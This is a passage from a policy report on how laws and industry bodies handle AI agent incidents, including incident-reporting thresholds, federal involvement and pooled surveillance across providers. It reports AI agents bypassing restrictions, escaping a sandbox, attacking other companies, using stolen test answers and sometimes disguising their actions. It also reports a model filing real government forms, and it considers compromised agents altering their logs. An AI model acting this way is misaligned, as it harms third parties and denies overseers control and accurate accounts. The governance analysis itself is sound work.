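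The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had sometimes disguised their actions, which makes deception more plausible.

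The incident also has to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. This exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena's reading is therefore closer to the text than that of KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

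The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial loss far from mass harm. They also note that most improvements in AI capability increase the possible consequences of agents' actions. There is a reasonable argument that the condition was met, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both together. But the law doesn't define how much added risk is "material".

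A developer can rarely answer such questions in the first days after an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to establish the facts that a report is supposed to uncover before they file it. New York and Illinois ease this problem slightly by requiring only a reasonable belief, but a company can reasonably believe that its agents deceived it without believing that catastrophic risk has increased.

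### Why the incident "did not meet the threshold"

On 10 August 2026, the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

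As quoted by Mission Local, neither statement goes through the four categories. Three of them do not apply because there were no injuries and no damage on the required scale, so the office must also have decided that the deception category did not apply. That was defensible on 10 August, but the decision would be harder today because METR and OpenAI published their evidence about the agents' behaviour on 26 August.

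The legislature chose the threshold deliberately. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion.

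Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

Even if the law had covered the intrusion, the report might have added little. OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The report would have needed only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list facts that would have been more useful, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it alerted those affected.

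The deadline matters more if a failure is still spreading. If the number of affected agents doubles every two days, it grows about 2.8-fold in 72 hours and 181-fold in 15 days. The 24-hour rule would apply only if someone's life or physical safety was at risk.

California has two other ways to learn about such problems. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that developers can be fined for breaking those commitments. The state could therefore penalise a company for mishandling an incident it did not have to report.

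The other source is employees who work on these risks. SB 53 protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. An engineer who saw the agents' message board in May would have needed reasonable cause to believe it showed such a danger, which would have been hard to establish before the agents attacked anyone.

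### Attempts to widen California's definition

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a computer or read private data. It also wanted stricter security rules for the development process.

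Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. Kimura also accepted that the new protections might be necessary.

The suspicion is reasonable for monitoring, which OpenAI says takes substantial engineering work and computing power. It is much less reasonable for reporting, because a short statement after an incident takes little work and the current law applies only to developers that can already afford enormous training runs. California could therefore widen the reporting duty without imposing the same monitoring requirements on smaller developers.

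On 18 September, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, he asked them to consider a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covers the incidents that large developers had recently reported. He also asked about placing independent auditors inside AI companies and requiring a way to shut models down. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier.

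The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists proposals including wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. It gives no new definition or deadline for incident reporting. The recommendations don't change SB 53, so its present threshold stands until the legislature amends it.

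A wider definition would bring in more reports to sort. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), advises California to treat triage as one of the first design choices in carrying out SB 53, because early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also advises the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims can conflict if the Office of Emergency Services has few staff. Four short facts are quick to read, but they may not show whether an incident is over or could still reach other companies. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office.

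New York may be able to move faster than California. Its new office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including what information developers must provide after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore ask for better reports, but its power to make developers report incidents outside the statutory definition is less certain.

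### The federal task force

Federal officials became involved in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted real forms to the US government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

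The state laws would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model was not attacking anything, but Anthropic told the government anyway. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training.

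The process Hoefer describes could affect the state systems, although officials were still designing it and a task force's demand does not have the force of a statute. All three state laws allow a federal standard to replace their own if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Once California designates such a standard, a developer can follow it instead of reporting to the state. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. Illinois would accept only a standard that also required independent audits.

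The designated federal standard can be a guidance document. A developer that opts in and then fails to follow the guidance violates state law, so designation would make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against that developer. California might then no longer receive the developer's reports.

### Confidential reports and other providers

California's legislature exempted incident reports from public-records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep at least the early reports private, since they may describe weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. Confidentiality also encourages developers to be candid, because they can admit mistakes to the state without giving the details to competitors and journalists.

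But developers still have reasons to limit what they report. Unlike CIRCIA, none of the three laws bars using a report as evidence in court. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the reports and is also the only official who can sue for penalties. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mission Local. A careful lawyer would probably advise a company to report only the required facts.

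None of the three statutes requires anyone to warn other providers, deployers or affected parties. California and Illinois allow officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the officials must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. New York allows its office to send reports to other government bodies. None of these provisions lists companies as recipients, although an exemption from public-records law doesn't by itself prevent an agency from issuing a general alert.

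The states will also publish less than other providers need. Each must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a developer reports an incident in Illinois in early January 2027, it might therefore not appear for almost two years. A provider checking whether its own agents have used the same compromised website needs the address within days.

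GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached and government evaluators. The public learned nothing about the incidents from the state reporting systems, although one was already in force.

Arnold and Llerena propose giving governments the power to share information with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They also suggest letting developers send a simple notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident. A government warning could name the affected service or the dangerous behaviour without naming the source provider. This would preserve much of the benefit of confidentiality, but there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess which one had reported.

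Secrecy is harder to justify when it keeps a warning from the company under attack. If OpenAI had told California about its agents' message board in May, the state could have passed the report to federal officials, but no official would have had to warn Hugging Face.

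## Shared surveillance across AI providers

AI providers could warn one another directly instead of waiting for a government to relay warnings. Health departments collect cases from all clinics to find outbreaks that no single clinic can see, and providers could pool reports of agent failures in the same way. Several bodies already collect some reports, but none is known to receive them from most providers fast enough to catch a failure while it is still spreading.

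### The population-scale monitoring gap

Reid and colleagues describe a population-scale monitoring gap in their August 2026 report. An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern they form with other organisations' agents.

Suppose thousands of households let agents choose their electricity supplier in an online marketplace. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. It then raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents move to another supplier, which does the same. Each household's agent has made a sensible purchase, and each supplier sees only a surge and then a collapse in demand. The marketplace operator is the only party that could see how many agents are switching at once.

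Reid and colleagues propose two remedies for companies whose agents meet under common rules, as in a marketplace. The agreement between the companies can require all participants to share information about their incidents. The shared infrastructure can also combine data from everyone's agents into measurements of the whole agent population.

Incident sharing works when a failure does visible damage at one company, because the others can then look for it in their own systems. But in the electricity example, nobody has an incident to report, so only the combined data would reveal the problem. The operator could then pause or slow switching, as stock exchanges do with trading when prices fall too fast.

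Reid and colleagues set no threshold or deadline for the mandatory reports, so participants would have to negotiate both. A marketplace could exclude a company that did not report. On the open internet, where OpenAI's agents used the German wiki, nobody can make reporting a condition of participation. For that setting, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations voluntarily share the patterns they observe.

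### What pooling buys

Suppose five providers each see an average of two cases a week in which an agent uses stolen credentials. One week, each of them sees four. If cases occur independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing at least *k* cases when the average is λ is then

P(X ≥ *k*) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

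For one provider, λ is 2 and *k* is 4, which gives 1 − 0.135 × 6.33, or about 14%. A count that high would occur in about one normal week in seven, so the provider could reasonably ignore it. Together, the five providers have seen 20 cases when they expected 10. The chance of a count that high in a normal week is about 0.3%, or about once in five and a half years.

Pooling also makes it easier to detect a real increase. A provider working alone would have to wait for seven cases in a week to keep its false alarms about as rare as the pool's.

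| | One provider, alarm at 7 cases | Five providers pooled, alarm at 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Chance of an alarm in the first week after the rate doubles everywhere | 11% | 53% |

These figures depend on four assumptions: providers count the same things in the same way, no case appears twice, one case doesn't make another more likely, and the expected number is right. The table shows how the pooled result changes when one of these assumptions fails.

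| Problem with the 20 reports | Correct comparison | Chance of a count at least that high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cases against 10 expected | 0.3% |
| Cases always come in pairs, because one faulty task causes two | 10 pairs against 5 expected | 3% |
| Five reports repeat a case that another provider has reported | 15 cases against 10 expected | 8% |
| Agent use has doubled since the providers measured the average | 20 cases against 20 expected | 53% |

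The pool is likely to count an incident twice when one provider's agent breaks into another's system, since both providers may report it. Agent use keeps growing, which can raise the number of failures even if the failure rate stays the same, so the pool needs to include how many tasks the agents carried out as well as how many went wrong.

Missing reports can hide an outbreak. If two of the five providers send no reports that week, the pool receives 12. When the usual 10 are expected, there is a 30% chance of receiving 12 or more, so the count would not raise an alarm. If the coordinator knows that two providers are missing, it can lower the expected count to 6, and the chance of 12 or more falls to 2%. Each provider should therefore send a weekly report even when it has seen nothing, so that the coordinator can distinguish a missing report from a week without incidents. Better monitoring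 at one provider can cause the opposite error by raising the count enough to look like an outbreak.

A pooled count can also hide trouble at a single provider. If one provider sees seven cases and the other four see two each, the total is 15. In a normal week, there is an 8% chance of a total that high, but only a 0.5% chance of a count as high as seven at that provider. The coordinator therefore has to watch each provider's count as well as the total.

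Even a reliable alarm shows only that there are more cases than usual. To find out whether they share an origin, someone has to match individual cases, as PulseNet does with bacteria.

### Records that two providers can match

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for what a record should contain, and draws on 23 experts from universities and companies. Its scheme is for reporting attacks on agents, but the paper suggests that the same description of an agent might also work for accidents. The table condenses the scheme and applies it to the hotel whose booking agent wrongly marked it as closed.

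| Information in the scheme | What it would contain in the hotel case |
|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The builder's email, and the steps by which the agent concluded that the hotel was closing |
| Data read and written, with its source | The listing before and after the change |
| Autonomy by design and in practice | Whether staff were supposed to approve changes, and whether anyone did |
| Tools available and tools used | The command that changed the listing |
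| Identity and chain of delegation | Which account the agent used, and who gave it the task |
| Agents involved and messages between them | The travel companies' agents that the booking agent wrote to |

The scheme separates what an agent was allowed to do from what it did. A company might give its agent 30 tools, and the agent might use only two of them during an incident. An investigator needs to know about those two to explain the incident, and needs the full list to judge what else could have happened.

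*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on the causes of incidents, which it groups into system factors (such as flawed training data), contextual factors (such as a web page with hidden instructions), and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. These categories would help a coordinator decide whether to warn every provider whose agents might read a harmful page or the developer of a model with flawed training.

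Early reports will often get the cause wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An outside deployer could hardly have worked that out from its own logs.

Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish between information that belongs in the report and information that companies should keep for investigators who request it. This division is sensible because full logs are large and contain a lot of private data. But companies must keep the logs long enough. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum may run out before anyone recognises an attack planted gradually. Their scheme also lists the authentication tokens that an agent used. Companies should keep those out of any shared pool, since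 anyone who stole the reports would also get working tokens. A token's owner and serial number would usually be enough.

To match two short records, providers need some detail that both contain, such as a web address, a file or a tool version. They can use a hash, a function that turns any data into a short code, to compare these details without revealing them. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The same data always gives the same code, so if agents from two providers downloaded the same corrupted file, the codes would match.

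Hashes work poorly for matching messages, because changing one comma changes the whole hash and agents often reword what they pass on. Providers could instead compare the order of actions, such as reading a page, opening an account and uploading a file. This method still works when messages are reworded, but it will sometimes match unrelated incidents. Hashes also don't fully hide the data behind them, because a competitor who suspects that a certain website is involved can hash its address and check whether the result is in the pool.

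Matching records also requires identifying whose agent each one describes. The digital signatures that Reid and colleagues propose for log segments would show which company submitted a record and whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether the events happened as recorded. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, although the technical standards exist. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began giving them free security certificates. A pool of known companies could start without a service that issues agent identities if each company numbered its own cases.

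### Who shares what today

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency NIST, separates reporting from sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The bodies in the table mostly share information.

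| | Who contributes | What it shares | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Its member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, in confidence | No published deadline |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that collects news stories | Public summaries | After press coverage |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it | Public records with links to sources | Usually after press coverage |
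| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft | AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool companies, researchers and others | Confidential reports, and later public findings | Four business days for the first report |
| FLARE-AI, an online reporting tool | Anyone | One report that can go to many organisations | When the reporter files it |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks from advanced models. The Forum is the only body discussed here in which the largest developers have already agreed to exchange confidential information. But outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works, because the members do not publish what they share or how quickly. Because it is made up of model developers, the Forum also leaves out most of the organisations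 that agents can damage, such as website owners.

The two public databases list most incidents late. Reid and colleagues point out that the databases record harms only after they become public, so they miss the subtle failures that companies find and fix internally. The takeover of the German wiki became public 94 days after the moderator first noticed it, so a database that relies on news reports could not have listed it sooner.

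The OECD has also published a common reporting framework that lists 29 details about an incident, seven of them mandatory. If reporters used it, databases could combine their records more easily, but the framework doesn't require anyone to report an incident or require recipients to warn others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in other safety-critical industries. It identifies seven design choices, including who submits a report, whether that person stays anonymous, and what happens after the report arrives.

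SAFE comes closest to a shared warning system for agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August. Several companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face, developed the draft. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the alliance has more than 120 members, and government agencies could take part as observers without control.

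Members would have to report an AI system that enters someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also have to report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report such an event even if its agent had mistaken a real website for part of a test, which happened several times in 2026.

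Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. Members would send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and they would report on their repairs within 90.

Four business days can be six calendar days if the incident starts on a Thursday. A failure that doubled every two days would grow eightfold in six days, so the direct notice to affected organisations matters more than the report to SAFE. But that notice reaches only the organisations the member already knows are affected. The draft would have SAFE look for recurring failures and recommend protections, which would help prevent future incidents but is slower than tracing who else is exposed to the current one.

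SAFE also covers only part of the monitoring gap. The hotel's false closure and the electricity agents' switching involve no break-in or leak, so members would probably not have to report them.

Participation is also uncertain. Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) reported at the alliance's launch that prominent companies were absent. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but NVIDIA is one of the sponsors. Absences matter because, in the pooled count, two missing providers out of five were enough to make an outbreak look normal.

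FLARE-AI addresses a different gap by letting people outside the AI companies send reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that organisations rarely pass reports on to others who need them. A flaw in one model is often present in others too. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher warning a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. With FLARE-AI, the researcher answers six required questions and up to 30 in all, and the tool produces one machine-readable report and suggests who should get it. It began as a demonstration in July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

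### Sharing without protection from lawsuits

The sponsors of SAFE compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The comparison leaves out much of the NASA system's appeal. NASA does not regulate airlines, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the agency that does. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would give legal protection to companies that disclose damaging facts.

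SAFE's members can promise not to use incident reports against each other, but only legislators can stop a regulator or a customer from doing so. Inviting government observers adds to the problem, since an observer's agency might later investigate the company that reported. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing information will be enough, but companies mostly share information about attacks by outsiders. They may be less willing to admit that their own agent attacked someone.

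Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation law as a better model. It combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and generally doesn't punish people for honest mistakes. This suggests lawmakers can require reporting while protecting the reporter.

### Competition law

Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange information that could help them fix prices or divide customers, but a report that agents are using a stolen password is unlikely to help with either. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats. But Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and revived it only temporarily the next month, so it is a weak basis for a permanent system. The exemption also might not cover reports about an agent that misreads an email, because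 no attack has taken place.

Failures that arise from interactions between agents are harder to detect through shared surveillance. To find out whether pricing agents are pushing up prices together, sellers would have to pool their prices, which could itself help them collude. They should instead send the data to a regulator or another neutral body, which could watch the market without showing sellers their rivals' prices.

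Joint action carries more legal risk than sharing information. If five providers agree to block a sixth company's agent because it seems to be spreading a failure, and they are wrong, the sixth company may accuse them of a boycott. Reid and colleagues find that operators have neither a forum for coordinating such a halt nor clear legal protection for it. It would be safer for the coordinator to publish the evidence and for each provider to decide separately whether to block the agent.

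### Privacy and trade secrets

An agent's logs may contain a customer's emails, medical questions or bank details. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that shared reports use fixed categories instead of free text, with enough reports in each category to conceal any one of them.

This is difficult when there are few reports. Ten reports a week make 520 a year. If each report names one of 20 models, ten tools and five kinds of harm, there are 1,000 possible combinations. Even if the reports were spread evenly, about 60% would have a combination no other report had, and someone who knew a little about the incident could recognise it. Leaving out the tool gives 100 combinations and about five reports for each, but then the pool would no longer show that a particular tool is causing trouble.

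A coordinator can also add a small random number to each published count, a technique called differential privacy. With a fairly typical setting, the published count would be off by about one or two. A jump from 10 to 20 would still be obvious, but a new kind of failure with only two reports could go unnoticed. The coordinator should therefore search for outbreaks in the exact counts and add noise only to the counts it publishes.

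Another approach is to share patterns but not the underlying data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection without exchanging customer data. AI providers could likewise each run the same search on their own logs and report only the matches.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause a reportable incident at a company just to force it to reveal trade secrets or other confidential information. Publishing only totals does not fully prevent leaks. If a rival submits five invented reports in a narrow category and the published total is six, the rival learns that another company had one real incident. The researchers propose matching the detail in each report to its purpose, so that a public report contains much less than one for a court case or for engineers who need to reproduce the failure.

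### False reports

False reports can make it look as if an outbreak is happening when there is none. In the pooled example, ten false reports in an ordinary week would raise the count from 10 to 20 and set off the alarm. Agents make this easy because one person can run many of them under different names. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each on average.

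Reid and colleagues want identity systems to link each agent to an accountable person or organisation, so that multiple accounts with the same owner count as one. A pool limited to known companies could do this immediately. To include reports from people like the wiki's moderator, the pool should also accept reports from the public. It could count unverified reports separately until someone has checked them.

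False information can also come from the agents under investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter its logs, or that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves no trace in the reports. Keeping logs where the agent can't change them protects against tampering. The risk of an attack designed to evade reporting is a reason to collect reports from the affected party too, since the attacker would then have to deceive two organisations.

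### Agents that no provider monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it on a private computer, where the developer doesn't see how it is used. Reid and colleagues add that such self-hosted agents often carry no verifiable identity, and that a company issuing identities to its own agents has no reason to issue them to other people's agents.

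A pool of model providers will therefore miss these agents altogether. Safety could even appear to improve when users were just moving from monitored services to their own machines. Reid and colleagues mention ways to detect patterns from partial information, but those methods are at an early stage, and nobody has settled who would run them.

Self-hosted agents still have to act through systems that other people own. They rent computing power, download tools, open accounts and post on websites. The companies that run those services can notice unusual activity without knowing which model is behind it. SAFE's draft invites cloud and tool companies to take part, which gives it an advantage over a pool made up only of model developers. However, small websites will rarely have anyone to watch their logs, and an agent that stays on its owner's computer until it does harm may leave no earlier sign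 to report.

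## What the reporting systems share and where AI agents differ

A duty to report warnings about AI agents has the same seven parts to settle whether the warnings go to a regulator or to a pool of providers. Health officials and security teams settled most of these parts years ago, and the table compares three of their systems with the AI laws. The EU column covers Article 55 because legislators have postponed the rules that give Article 73 its effect.

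| Part | International Health Regulations | California disease reporting | EU Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States, including on signs of outbreaks abroad | Doctors and laboratories | Manufacturers | Model providers | Frontier developers |
| Threshold | May become an international emergency | Listed disease, unusual disease or outbreak | Exploited flaw or severe incident | Serious incident, mostly actual harm | Mostly death, injury or mass damage |
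| Deadline and clock | 24 hours from assessment | From immediately to one working day for the diseases compared earlier | 24 hours from awareness | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days from discovery in California; 72 hours from reasonable belief elsewhere |
| Recipient | WHO | Local health officer | ENISA and a national response team | AI Office | State agencies |
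| Onward warning | WHO tells other states under set conditions | Health department traces contacts | Response team tells its counterparts; manufacturer tells users | None required | None required |
| Contents | Known facts, then updates | Diagnosis and patient's details | Brief warning, then two fuller reports | Events, model and cause, under the Code | Date, short description and reasons it qualifies |
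| Protection or penalty | Confidential at first; no fines | Patient confidentiality; silence is a misdemeanor | Fines | Fines | Exempt from public-records law; fines for large developers |

### Four features that the AI laws only partly copy

The older duties start before anyone knows how bad an event will be. A state must tell WHO about an event that "may constitute" an international emergency, and California doctors report measles on suspicion. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the 2024 amendments also strengthened the step below notification. A state that knew too little to complete the Annex 2 test could previously choose to keep WHO informed, and now it "should" do so.

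The AI laws also accept doubt, but about the cause of the harm. A developer may have to report before it is certain that its model was responsible, yet in nearly every category the harm must already have happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise this requirement in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* because a developer may discover that someone has copied its model's weights but be unable to see any resulting harm. They propose a short list of events that always call for escalation, as a single case of smallpox does under the International Health Regulations.

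A report is more useful if the recipient has to act on it. WHO must offer to help investigate a potential emergency. Under the amended text, it must also immediately pass a notification to the International Atomic Energy Agency if the event falls within that agency's remit. The EU response team that receives a vulnerability report must forward it. CERT/CC, by contrast, can decline a case. The AI Office and the state agencies have no duty to pass on warnings. According to GovAI, the EU also does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons.

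The older systems also collect reports of the same event from more than one source. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim's November 2025 study of nine US industries, cites records of aircraft colliding with wildlife. Air traffic staff sent 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. A second reporter can therefore be useful even when the event is already known.

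AI companies have similar gaps in what they can see. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Yet Article 55 and the state laws place the reporting duty on the developer alone.

The EU has done better at asking for details in stages than the state laws, which require a short statement but no fuller account later. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's form first asks what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. But it also asks for an "end date" without defining one. When a failure spreads, the harm could continue elsewhere for weeks after the provider fixes its agent.

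### Mandatory, confidential and blame-free reporting

Wei and Heim's nine industries range from nuclear power to pesticides. Few of the reporting systems in these industries are meant both to hold companies responsible and to help people learn from mistakes, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to withhold facts that others could learn from.

Mandatory reporting can still change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used this loophole to avoid reporting thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives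 a developer much more room to avoid reporting than that exemption did.

Confidential reporting has its best record in aviation. NASA's system, which largely shields people who report from penalties, has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Having a trusted organisation receive the reports is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in joining.

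AI may turn out more like rail than aviation, because developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

Freedom from blame matters most for near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that required reports only for major harm would miss more than 99% of them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if their reports could not be used in lawsuits. Companies may respond differently, but they have at least as much to lose in court.

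These findings favour a compulsory channel for serious events, with penalties for failing to report, and a separate, protected channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot fine the reporter. In 2024 CSET argued for adding a channel for the public, because each kind of reporting has gaps on its own.

Wei and Heim did not compare the benefits of reporting with its costs, and they left out attacks on AI systems by outsiders. That exclusion is hard to apply to agents. The July intrusion, for example, was both a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face.

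### Speed, logs and central control

Measles takes about 12 days to pass from one person to the next, so a 24-hour deadline is a twelfth of that time. For a failure that passes between agents every hour, the equivalent deadline would be five minutes. If each case caused two more (R = 2), a 24-hour deadline would allow 24 generations of spread, and the last alone would contain 2^24, or about 17 million, new cases, more than most networks could hold. Fast spread therefore strengthens the case for notice on suspicion and for automatic reports like those from laboratories, and weakens the case for copying deadlines of a day or more. Some agent failures are much slower, though. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for about a month.

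Agents can also leave better records than patients, who may not remember what they ate two weeks ago. This strengthens the case for copying contact tracing, since a provider with good logs can list the outside services its agent used. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not record enough to trace an incident, and Wei and Heim add that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to preserve logs, which GovAI also recommends.

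A provider can often suspend an AI agent for all its customers at once, which health authorities cannot do with a disease such as measles. This strengthens the case for telling the source provider directly, as a researcher tells a software vendor about a flaw, and weakens the case for broad warnings that ask thousands of deployers to act separately. Providers lose this ability when people run open-weight models on their own computers. A sudden shutdown can also harm deployers that depend on the model, much as travel bans harmed South Africa.

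### Companies with reasons to stay silent

Unlike a doctor who reports measles, a provider that reports its own agent may have caused the harm, and it may lose customers and face a lawsuit. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it. In this respect, a provider is more like a government that fears travel bans if it reports an outbreak, or a vendor with a flaw in its product.

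OpenAI's experience after July gives other companies some reason to hesitate before reporting incidents. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October, California's Attorney General had subpoenaed OpenAI and there were reports of a federal probe into several developers. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but customers can still sue over the facts in the report.

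Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and OpenAI asked California for a stricter law, but OpenAI confirmed the wiki takeover only after outsiders had found it. Companies' conflict of interest weakens the case for copying US states' voluntary reporting to CDC and strengthens the case for collecting reports from affected parties, who usually have less to hide.

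### Attackers and harms without a pathogen

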